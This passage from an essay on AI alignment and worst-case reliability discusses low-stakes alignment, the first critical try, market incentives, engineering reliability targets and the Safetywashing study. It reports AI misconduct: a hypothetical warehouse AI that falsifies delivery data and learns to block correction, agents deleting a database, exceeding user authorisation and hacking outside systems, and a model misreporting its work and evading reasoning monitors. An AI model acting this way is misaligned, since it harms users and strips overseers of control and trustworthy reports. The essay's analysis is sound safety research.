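Even this is hard when the system knows more than its judges. In his AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano considers an AI that writes emails for him. He could rate each email before it goes out, but an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may know much better than he does which ones get a friendly reply. He could instead wait for the reply, or judge after three years whether the AI helped him build a lasting friendship. Waiting makes the result easier to judge but gives the AI more room to manipulate the measures he uses. An infrastructure bill is even harder to judge, since a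 thousand people reading two drafts may be unable to tell which is better.

A commenter on *Low-stakes alignment* pointed out that this leaves more of the original problem unsolved than it first appears. The model never has to generalise far to unfamiliar cases, because developers keep retraining it. But the training signal must then be right about those cases, so the objective has to generalise to them instead.

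### An assumption about the world

Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarised the post in his *Alignment Newsletter* and presented low stakes as a way to make the vague term "outer alignment" precise. Without assuming low stakes, it is unclear whether a reward function must encourage good behaviour in every possible situation or only on the training data. In the low-stakes setting, it has to encourage the right behaviour on the decisions the system actually faces. Shah stressed that nobody expected the assumption to hold in practice.

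Shah initially thought that other assumptions would work as well, such as assuming that the system is trying to optimise the true reward function. Christiano replied that this assumption is unclear when a reward function extends to new inputs in several reasonable ways. He also told Filan that if researchers assumed part of an algorithm would work, they would drift towards designs that relied mostly on that part. Low stakes are a feature of the environment, so researchers cannot exploit that assumption in the same way. Shah accepted the point and revised his published opinion.

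The separation is not perfect. Christiano conceded that $U$ depends partly on the training procedure, which leaves some room for cheating. Another commenter wondered whether work that assumes low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how the problem can arise. It outlines an argument that an AI company could safely use a language-model agent internally to help with AI research. The company would train the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer to help a judge assess it, and would keep training it during use. The argument requires the setting to be low-stakes under Christiano's definition with $\rho$ and $k$. One reason given for the low-stakes assumption is that continued training would leave the agent only the harmful actions that debate fails to catch. The assumption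 then rests partly on debate, the method it is supposed to support. If debate misses one very destructive action, $\rho$ is large and the setting is not low-stakes.

### Low stakes can still end badly

A series of decisions can be high-stakes even if each one is low-stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and happens in small steps. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if humans didn't understand each step well enough to stop it. The harm would build up gradually rather than through a sudden takeover.

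His bound doesn't exclude this outcome, because it assumes a good objective. With $k = 10$ and a million decisions, the system loses at most 1% of the value at stake to learning errors. If a flaw in the objective loses a tenth of $\rho$ on every decision, the total loss is 10%, and more training doesn't reduce it because the system is learning exactly what the flawed objective rewards.

Christiano told Filan that when he pictures a failure of alignment, he usually imagines the world gradually drifting "off the rails". He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever happens. That person doesn't know whom to talk to or hold accountable. People in this position may not resist much, because they can't tell whether things are going badly.

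They may also find it hard to reverse course. If AI systems do almost all the work, people have nobody comparable to delegate to instead. Christiano imagines 10 billion humans alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability, which by then could stop anyone from taking the work back. After many small transfers of responsibility, a single further decision can therefore have large consequences, so a developer who measured $\rho$ at the start would have to keep measuring it.

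### The high-stakes remainder

The rest of alignment concerns decisions whose harm developers cannot undo by retraining the system. If an agent wipes the only copy of a hospital's records, its developer can train on the episode, and the next version may never do it again, but the records are still gone. A sufficiently bad decision would leave nobody able to retrain the system.

Christiano gave Filan the example of a system that works well but, once in every quadrillion decisions, decides to start killing all the humans. At a billion decisions a day, the system would take about 2,700 years on average to reach such a decision, but at a trillion a day it would take less than three. He groups rare failures like this with distribution shift because both involve situations missing from the training data, either because conditions have changed or because the case was too rare to come up.

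Researchers working on this half can make the opposite simplification, assuming a good objective but no second chances. They suppose that they can recognise a catastrophe when one occurs, or can trust their assessment of the system's actions, and try to build a system that never causes one, even under unfamiliar conditions. Christiano started with low stakes partly because he could define them, but didn't quite know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes.

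He doesn't expect the eventual techniques to divide neatly into low-stakes and high-stakes ones. Adversarial training, for instance, requires a specification of which outputs count as failures, and he thinks writing a good one is probably much like finding a good objective. He also expects a good objective to require some way of finding out what the model knows. This could help against a treacherous model, which in some sense knows about the problem its developers are looking for.

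The standard of success also has to change. Christiano's bound, like the usual guarantees in online learning, lets the total shortfall keep growing. After a million decisions, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, which is acceptable if the unit is a cent but useless if it is a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* therefore aims for "subconstant" regret in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning that the total shortfall must approach zero as the planned number of decisions grows. This requires the designer to choose the algorithm's settings based on the planned number of decisions.

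### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, is more pessimistic about high stakes in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that people may at some point build AI capable of destroying them. If its alignment fails, they cannot learn from the failure and try again, so they must succeed on the "first critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, places this try at the first point when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. In Christiano's notation, $\rho$ then covers nearly everything, and developers may get no further chance to retrain.

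Yudkowsky supports the argument with an example from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used sigmoids, complicated functions that are bad at passing training signals through many layers. Researchers eventually discovered and popularised a much simpler function, $\max(x, 0)$, which works far better. He expects that on the first critical try people will be using the equivalent of sigmoids throughout. He thinks humanity could solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries.

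Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but not that people can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures before then. The first claim describes only the consequences of failure, while the probability of failure depends largely on whether the second is true.

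Carlsmith likewise notes that developers can learn from failures that don't end in disaster, for instance by catching AI systems that attempt to take over. People do sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. In a comment quoted in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Sam Marks adds that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* builds a strategy on similar hopes. It prioritises safeguards that catch and correct a misaligned model, even if developers never learn to get alignment right at the outset.

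These replies work only if the practice resembles the critical case, and Carlsmith recognises that doubt about this is central to the worry. Christiano gave Filan an example of how practice could go wrong. An AI that manages warehouses is rewarded when the data show that deliveries are going well, so it falsifies the data. Its developers find out and train it on the episode. It may learn to concentrate on deliveries, or it may learn to stop the developers from ever correcting the record next time. Both lessons fit the training data, and a small test might not reveal which one the AI learned.

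Christiano is still unconvinced by arguments that such motives would stay completely hidden. Some misaligned systems might want only a good performance review and cheat in obvious ways to get one, which would give researchers something to study. The dispute is therefore about whether enough dangerous systems will show their misalignment while they are still weak. The first-critical-attempt argument explains why that evidence is valuable but leaves open whether researchers will get it.

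### Is the low-stakes problem mostly solved?

A later reviewer of *Low-stakes alignment* wrote that existing techniques are good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem. Because of edge cases, the reviewer did not expect anything close to a formal proof, but concluded that outer alignment in Christiano's sense is mostly solved. As support, the reviewer noted that stories of AI catastrophe now rely more on a deceptive AI that changes the world abruptly and irreversibly.

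This is weak support, since people may tell different stories for many reasons. The behaviour of current models is better evidence. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most large language models pretty well aligned despite some issues. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* says its estimate of the danger has fallen over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Dalrymple also finds current models more aligned than he had expected.

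All three works nonetheless deny that alignment as a whole is solved. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done, and Dalrymple's lower estimate of the existential risk from AI is still 5%. Neither figure refutes the reviewer, because both also cover high-stakes alignment. Transformer quotes a remark that is more damaging to the reviewer's view, that today's alignment work is "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman.

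Christiano's low-stakes problem includes superhuman systems. Its hardest cases are decisions that people can't judge even with time to look, such as the choice between two infrastructure bills. Good behaviour on tasks that people can check is weak evidence about whether an objective would work in these cases, and the reviewer offers no measurements of them. The claim is plausible for low-stakes work that people can evaluate, such as drafting routine emails or correcting small programs, but it remains unproven for work they can't evaluate, where Christiano expects gradual deterioration.

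## The view that ordinary capability progress will deliver reliability

On one view of AI safety, worst-case reliability does not need its own research programme. Rare, severe failures are failures of competence, and developers already compete to make their systems more competent. The progress that raises average scores should therefore make severe failures rarer too.

Much of the view's appeal comes from a distinction Rohin Shah drew in a comment on Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. Shah pointed out that Christiano's definition, which concerns motives and not ability, divides the work of building a useful AI system into giving it the right motivation and making it competent enough to act on that motivation well.

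### Motivation and competence

Shah thought the most urgent part of the problem lay in the system's motivation. A well-motivated system can still make mistakes, but he expected it to be easy to get such a system to realise that it should help people understand their own values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. It can later acquire the skills it lacks at first.

One could easily conclude from this that reliability can be left to the market. An agent that deletes a hospital's records because it mistakes them for duplicates has the right motivation but lacks competence, and companies spend heavily on competence anyway. Neither Shah nor Christiano drew that conclusion, and Christiano wrote that it was not obvious to him that alignment should take priority over other aspects of safety.

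Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, objected that some urgent problems take skill as well as good intentions. His examples were helping people understand their values and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. Dai agreed that a well-motivated system would easily see that it should help, "but actually helping seems much harder."

He also doubted that caution would provide enough time. A system can avoid irreversible, high-impact actions only if it can identify them, and which actions count depends on what people value. If the system is slightly unsure about those values, it can avoid whatever would be irreversible under any plausible version of them, but if it is very unsure, this rules out almost every option, including doing nothing.

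Dai's more unusual worry was that a helpful system might damage people's values by accident. Machine-learning models go wrong on inputs unlike their training data, and human judgement may fail in the same way. A system trying to improve people's lives could end up searching for options they cannot resist, or for moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

Shah partly agreed, writing that defending people against manipulation probably takes great competence, which a system cannot acquire slowly while the manipulation is under way. He still considered the problem further off. Christiano conceded that it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and said he should not have called the problems outside his definition less urgent.

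His reason for working on alignment first was "entirely quantitative". He put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years" at more than a third, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20% of the value of the future:

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 20\% \div 20 \approx 0.3\% \text{ per year}$$

He guessed that work on how society's values change might be ten times less cost-effective. The figures were rough even in 2018, but they are the right kind of basis for deciding whether failures of competence can wait. That decision depends on how much harm the failures will do and how quickly ordinary progress will reduce them, and the motivation-competence split provides neither number.

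### Better understanding and fewer errors

The most direct argument for the view is that many severe errors come from ignorance. An agent that understands its situation better will notice that a file is the only copy, or that an instruction makes sense only as a typing error. It will also be better at recognizing when it doesn't know something and should ask.

Understanding also helps with cases that never came up in training. A system that understands why destroying the only copy of a record is bad doesn't need to have seen that particular record before. Consistent with this argument, Rabanser and colleagues found that the most capable models from each developer broke the rules of a simulated customer-service job least often, though the study's other measures of reliability gave more mixed results.

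Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), whose lead author is Shah, makes a distinction similar to the one in his comment. It separates misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. In its example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes a blackout because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

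The DeepMind paper focuses on misuse and misalignment and gives much less space to mistakes. In misuse, a hostile user works against the safeguards, and in misalignment, the AI system itself does. Mistakes involve no adversary and happen because the world is complicated, so Shah and his co-authors expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to keep severe mistakes rare.

This is a reason to think mistakes are manageable, but it is not quite the view that capability progress will fix them. Engineers may already know how to test a grid controller, limit its authority and introduce it in stages, but they still have to do that work deliberately. The DeepMind position is also weaker for failures too rare to appear in tests, because engineers can't correct them through testing.

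Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, argued that good intentions don't guarantee mild errors, because a well-meaning agent's mistakes can take the form of sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for the user. In her example, an assistant called Alpha becomes convinced that it is in a simulation run by another AI, Beta. Alpha then takes an irreversible action that the user would want in the simulated world but that is disastrous in the real one.

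Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but would find it quite surprising, especially if developers were aiming for corrigible systems, which let people correct them or switch them off. He argued that if Alpha could predict that the user would say no, it would not be corrigible, and it would be hard to argue that it was trying to help. Kosoy answered that Alpha might not predict a refusal, because the user in the simulated world would agree. She added that to require corrigibility as well is to concede that good intentions are not enough.

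Shah also saw no argument that the error in the example was more likely than a system pursuing the wrong goal. Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the harm is great and a solution may take a long time to find.

Shah's argument is stronger on probability, because Kosoy gave no estimate of how often a capable system would come to believe in Beta. But Kosoy's general point doesn't depend on simulations. Competence helps an agent carry out plans as well as judge them, so a strong agent with one false belief can do more damage than a weak agent with the same belief. More understanding makes the false belief less likely, but the argument from understanding leaves out the greater damage the belief could cause.

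Kosoy also offered a more mundane example, which casts doubt on the split itself. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers what a person wants from how the person behaves. If the system starts from a poor model of human behaviour, it may infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue it. It is hard to say whether such a system is trying to help but mistaken, or trying to do something else. The answer seems to depend partly on how people interpret the algorithm. A developer who classifies the failure as one of competence may therefore be wrong to expect capability progress to fix it.

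There is a second way for harm to rise while errors become less frequent. People give better systems more to do. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company's GPT-6 Astra model marked "a real shift in what kind of work people can delegate to AI". If a model makes $n$ decisions, each with a chance $q$ of a serious error that costs $L$, the expected harm is

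$$n \times q \times L$$

Expected harm can rise even if a new model cuts $q$ to a tenth. If its owner lets it make 20 times as many decisions, with five times as much at stake in each, the expected harm is ten times what it was. The owner could leave the agent's duties unchanged, but companies usually buy a better agent to give it more work.

### Who pays for a failure

Another argument for optimism is that customers won't buy unreliable products, so developers have a strong incentive to make them reliable, whether or not anyone calls the work safety research. Optimists in online debates about AI risk add that even a 1% chance of severe failure would be terrible for a product, and that reliable services can make a lot of money.

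Buyers seem to care about reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study by the AI developer Anthropic in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI among more than 80,000 people around the world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the related idea that a travel-booking agent must fail in real conditions before its developer can learn from those failures, and people may be unwilling to be test subjects. If customers won't use a product until it works, the developer loses money in the meantime.

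The pressure to make a product reliable often comes only after it has failed. Rabanser and colleagues list products whose agents seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Incidents like these give a company strong reasons to fix its product, which is enough when the customer can recover from the first failure, as most can.

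The greater difficulty is that customers pay to avoid harm to themselves, not harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality. Suppose a flaw in an agent will cost its customers $2 million and other people $40 million, and the developer could remove it for $5 million. Removing it would prevent $42 million in losses, but customers will pay at most $2 million extra for the repaired agent, so a developer that thinks only of sales will leave the flaw in place.

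The law can correct this by making the developer pay for harm to outsiders. Full liability would make the $5 million repair well worth its cost to the developer. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives it no further reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. The incentive is therefore weakest for the largest catastrophes, which matter most to worst-case reliability.

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 did not involve customers. Bensinger recounts that in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions similar unauthorised access to systems of the United Nations and the Australian government. No one had bought the agents' work, so no buyer could have refused to pay for it. The incidents did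 hurt OpenAI's public image, which gave it a reason to respond, but the pressure came from politicians, the press and other outsiders rather than from customers.

Buyers also respond only to what they can see. A product with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster will please nearly all of its customers for a long time. Developers can then increase sales by making the product seem safe, which usually but not always requires making it safer. The commercial argument is persuasive for frequent, visible failures that harm the customer, but much less so for rare failures that harm someone else.

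### How accurate is accurate enough?

The last argument is that a perfectly accurate system would need no separate work on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only in the limit of perfect accuracy. They note the same pattern in fairness research, where a perfectly accurate classifier treats every group equally well because it makes no errors.

They expect models to stay far from that limit, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as capabilities grow. This part of the reply is less convincing, because a company that uses an agent to change airline bookings doesn't care that a new benchmark is harder. Its task may stay roughly the same for years while models get closer to doing it perfectly. The better reply is that a perfect benchmark score may not transfer to the company's task, since small variations in the input can sharply reduce performance.

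The optimistic view doesn't require perfection, because failures may become rare enough that nobody minds how unpredictable they are. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list this among the reasons they might be wrong. They think high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it.

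Their doubt depends on the shape of progress. Continuing the recent trend as a straight line, they calculated, would bring agents to 100% reliability in only three years. They reject the straight line because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. If $u_0$ is today's failure rate and each tenfold reduction takes $\tau$ years, the rate after $t$ years is

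$$u(t) = u_0 \times 10^{-t/\tau}$$

If the failure rate falls tenfold every $\tau$ years, an agent that starts at 90% success reaches three nines (99.9%) after $2\tau$ years and five nines (99.999%) after $4\tau$, but it never reaches 100%. Five nines would take eight years if $\tau$ were two years, and two years if $\tau$ were six months. Rabanser and colleagues admit that time will tell, which is fair because they expect equal difficulty but have not measured it.

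Even five nines may not be enough. Over a million decisions, a system that succeeds 99.999% of the time fails about ten times. Whether that is tolerable depends on what share of the failures are catastrophic. Call that share $c$, so that the rate of catastrophe is

$$u \times c$$

If one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic, five nines of reliability gives a catastrophe rate of one in 100 million. At that rate, the chance of any catastrophe over a million decisions is about 1%, as calculated earlier. If every failure is catastrophic, the rate at five nines is a thousand times too high to keep the chance at 1%.

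The optimist's case is strongest if $c$, the share of failures that are catastrophic, stays constant. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate then cuts the rate of catastrophe tenfold, and developers get worst-case reliability as a by-product of average-case competence. But $c$ could rise. A developer who corrects the most frequent failures might cut the total failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 without reducing a class of catastrophic failures that occurs once in a million decisions. In that case $c$ would grow from 0.1% to 10%, and the rate of catastrophe would not change. An advocate therefore needs evidence about severe failures in particular, since the success rate can rise whether or not catastrophes become rarer.

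### GPT-6.1 Astra

A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 gives some support to both sides. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. In internal tests, the model deceived users more than its predecessor had, sometimes misreporting what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

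Someone who trusts incentives can point out that nobody had to force the decision to hold back. It was expensive, because it came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and Anthropic released a competing model the same day. Customers can also be expected to punish faults like these. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts wants the agent to stay within its instructions and report honestly.

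It is harder to say how much of the incentive came from customers. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was seeking an order to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. The decision is good evidence that a company under commercial, legal and political pressure will sometimes withhold a model, but it doesn't show how much each one mattered. Because the faults mainly threatened users, the case is also a poor test of what a developer does when a failure would hurt only outsiders.

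Sceptics of this view can point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes as more capable at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. An agent should push through obstacles, but training that rewards this persistence can also teach it to get past missing permissions.

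OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (quoted by Bensinger).

One model's poor result doesn't establish a trend, and the models before it moved in both directions. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI credits this improvement partly to changes in the training data and in how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. These were deliberate alignment measures, so the improvement is weak evidence that greater capability alone would have produced it.

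The case also shows that DeepMind's distinction is hard to apply. If GPT-6.1 Astra used an outside service because it failed to realise that the user would object, it made a mistake, and better understanding might prevent the next one. If it realised this and went ahead, the failure was misalignment, and better understanding might only make the model more effective. The action is the same in both cases, so an observer needs evidence about what the model knew.

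Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slows its releases. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes system card results in which the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The delay gave OpenAI time to produce a more capable model that it was willing to sell, but most alignment scores stayed roughly where they had been in September.

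## The view that worst-case reliability is a separate safety problem

People who consider worst-case reliability a separate problem accept that better models make fewer mistakes, but they doubt that ordinary progress will make severe failures rare enough. Such failures hardly appear in the training data, and each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes a lot of work. Industries with very low failure rates achieved them through methods that have little to do with average performance.

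### The weak training signal

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.1 per input, and one input in a million triggers a severe failure with a loss of 10. That failure contributes

$$10^{-6} \times 10 = 0.00001$$

to the average, or 0.01% of it. A change to the model that lowered the loss on ordinary inputs by 0.1% would lower the average by 0.0001, ten times as much as eliminating the failure. Training would favour that change even if it also made the severe failure ten times as common.

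The developer probably wouldn't notice. A random sample of a million inputs contains the failure once on average, and 37% of such samples don't contain it at all. If losses on single inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, random variation moves the average over a million inputs by about 0.0003, which is 30 times the failure's contribution.

Raising the loss to match the failure's true harm can affect what the model learns only if the failure appears in the sample. If the loss were a million instead of 10, the failure would contribute 1 to the average, ten times as much as everything else combined. But even when the failure does appear, the model may learn to avoid that one input without learning what made it dangerous. A developer who wanted 100 examples would need about 100 million inputs and a way to recognise the failure each time.

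Searching for rare failures or writing examples of them takes less work than waiting for them to appear in ordinary inputs. If one input in a million triggers a failure, adding 1,000 examples of such inputs to a million ordinary ones makes them about a thousand times as common in training as in use. This work deliberately targets rare failures and may not improve the average score.

The argument assumes that a model learns to handle rare cases only by training on them, but better general understanding can also help with cases missing from training. The weak training signal from rare cases matters most for failures that don't share a cause with common errors. An agent that processes invoices perfectly may still obey an instruction that a thief has hidden in one, and training on more invoices without such instructions would not correct this.

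### The cost of each nine

Rabanser and colleagues think high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%), and they expect each nine to be about as hard to gain as the last. The table applies these levels to an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day.

| Success rate | Average failures | Tasks needed to collect 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 a day | 1,000 |
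| 99% | 10 a day | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 a day | 100,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 every 100 days | 10 million |

The last column suggests that each new nine of reliability may be harder to reach than the one before. If developers improve an agent by studying its failures, they need ten times as many tasks at each new nine to collect the same number of failures. Steps of equal difficulty would be fairly good news, since steady effort would keep cutting the failure rate tenfold.

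Experience with conventional software supports this. In the comments on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an engineer from large cloud systems reports that beyond about three nines (99.9%), each further improvement is far more expensive. The team must leave out features that are too complex to prove correct, make changes more slowly and monitor the system more closely. This is one person's account, but it shows why competition might not produce higher reliability, because companies that compete on features and speed would have to give up some of both.

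Engineers often gain nines through redundancy. Another commenter, who has worked on distributed systems and knows how to turn two nines into four or five, suggests approaching a data centre full of AI systems like the problem of building reliable institutions from unreliable people. If two systems each fail on 1% of tasks independently, both fail on only 0.01%. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, both fail on about 0.11%, so the second system adds roughly one nine instead of two.

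In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with critical software. They have little doubt that independently developed backups improve reliability, but think it is very difficult to say by how much in any particular case.

### What aviation and industry do

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how aviation arrived at its target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The overall objective is less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each one may occur at a rate of at most

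$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

The billion-hour figure therefore applies to each way of failing, not to the whole aircraft. If a fleet flies 50 million hours in total, a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of ever occurring. The calculation also needs a list of the ways the aircraft can fail, and nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI agent.

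Industrial control uses four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a protective function may fail dangerously. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit for SIL 4, the strictest level, as a probability below $10^{-5}$, but do not say whether this is per hour or per demand. For equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the standard's range for SIL 4 is $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, so their figure is at the strict end of that range.

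Meeting such targets takes more than well-made parts. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance for American aircraft designers, a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing. Designers should also assume further failures on the same flight, unless the combined failures are extremely improbable. A similar European text, *AMJ 25.1309*, recommends combining techniques such as high-quality parts and backup systems. A backup hydraulic system adds weight and doesn't improve how an aircraft flies on an ordinary day.

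Bloomfield and Rushby describe the wider process in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, set safety requirements and check that those requirements cover the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, and build and verify it. Finally, they assemble an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

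Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the implementation met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, which in the fatal 737 MCAS crashes did not address the likelihood and hazards of a single-sensor fault. Software that followed those requirements more accurately would not have prevented the crashes.

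Reliability engineers also study near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and written by an engineer from oil refining and chemicals, lists investigating them among the discipline's methods. An agent that almost deletes a database and then completes its task earns full marks on most benchmarks, but a reliability engineer would want to investigate the near-deletion.

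These practices support Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that it is "not sufficient to just try harder" to reach high reliability. They don't prove that AI needs the same practices. Unlike a better-made aircraft part, a more capable AI system might be better at anticipating hazards. It could also help its developers with hazard analysis, though someone would still have to ask for the analysis and act on it.

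### A specified system in a known environment

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher and physicist, objects that high-reliability engineering depends on knowing exactly what a system should do and where. At the engineering firm where he used to work, a sensor had to report a given quantity at fixed intervals, with limited noise, under stated conditions. He asks what the equivalent specification would be for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for Amazon's cloud business in 1994, because that kind of business didn't exist yet.

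Bloomfield and Rushby see the same difficulty in present systems. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build into their products, so its developer doesn't know the environment or the hazards in advance. Engineers also don't understand a learned model well enough to verify it, so they must rely on methods like random testing, which give little confidence.

One reply is that engineers need to specify only what must not happen. A commenter on Byrnes's essay cites Nancy Leveson's work on industrial accidents, in which engineers list unwanted outcomes and the system states that make them possible. If lightning would destroy a device, "outside during a thunderstorm" is a state to prevent, whatever else the device does. A company can decide that its agent must never hold permission to delete its only backup, even if it can't list everything the agent should do.

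Byrnes doubts that prohibitions will be enough for very capable systems. If developers want an AI to follow the letter of a list of prohibitions, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If they want it to follow the spirit, the list could just say "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to make an AI obey that reliably either. His argument is persuasive for an AI that searches for ways around its rules, but weaker for limits that other software enforces, because an agent can't gain a permission by reinterpreting a rule.

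Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such external limits in the form of guards, which are simpler programs that check a complex system's behaviour while it runs. Nuclear plants, for example, keep pressure, temperature and flow within safe ranges without modelling every detail of the core. A guard works best when checking an action is easier than choosing it. It is easy to check that a refund does not exceed the original payment, but much harder to check a new business strategy.

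Another commenter proposes starting with narrow tasks, such as making a model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be 99.99% reliable there and still fail most of the time at high speed in cold rain. He thinks extending results from the track to the road requires a deep understanding of the car.

He still considers high-reliability practices the minimum for a system that must work the first time in a new situation. His former colleagues built a Parker Solar Probe component that worked in the sun's corona, even though nobody could test it there beforehand. He expects the specification for an advanced AI to describe motives or dispositions more than actions, and he admits that he doesn't know how to write it.

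The objection therefore makes aviation less useful as a guide, but it doesn't support leaving the problem to capability progress. If the known methods don't fit AI, people need to adapt them or invent new ones, which is more work than copying them.

### Three tests of a separate problem

Whether this work is called "safety" affects who does it and who pays for it. Three questions make the dispute more concrete.

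- **The market test:** would developers do the work anyway? The incentive argument suggests that they will when failures are visible and hurt their customers.
- **The tracking test:** does progress on the property merely follow general capability? If so, people who want the property may only have to wait.
- **The methods test:** does the work need techniques that developers don't use to raise average scores?

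A property can count as a separate problem by one test but not by another. Aircraft makers have strong commercial reasons to prevent crashes, yet preventing them takes specialised methods. Conversely, developers could neglect a property that would have improved anyway as systems became more capable.

### The *Safetywashing* study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out the best-known version of the tracking test. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and standardised the scores in a matrix $B$, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then found the direction $PC_1$ along which the models differed most, and gave model $i$ the capability score

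$$(B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

The capability score is a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores, with more weight on benchmarks that separate the models well. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark scores. The researchers then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer behaviour. A rank correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed.

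| Safety benchmark | Desired behaviour | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
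| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% |

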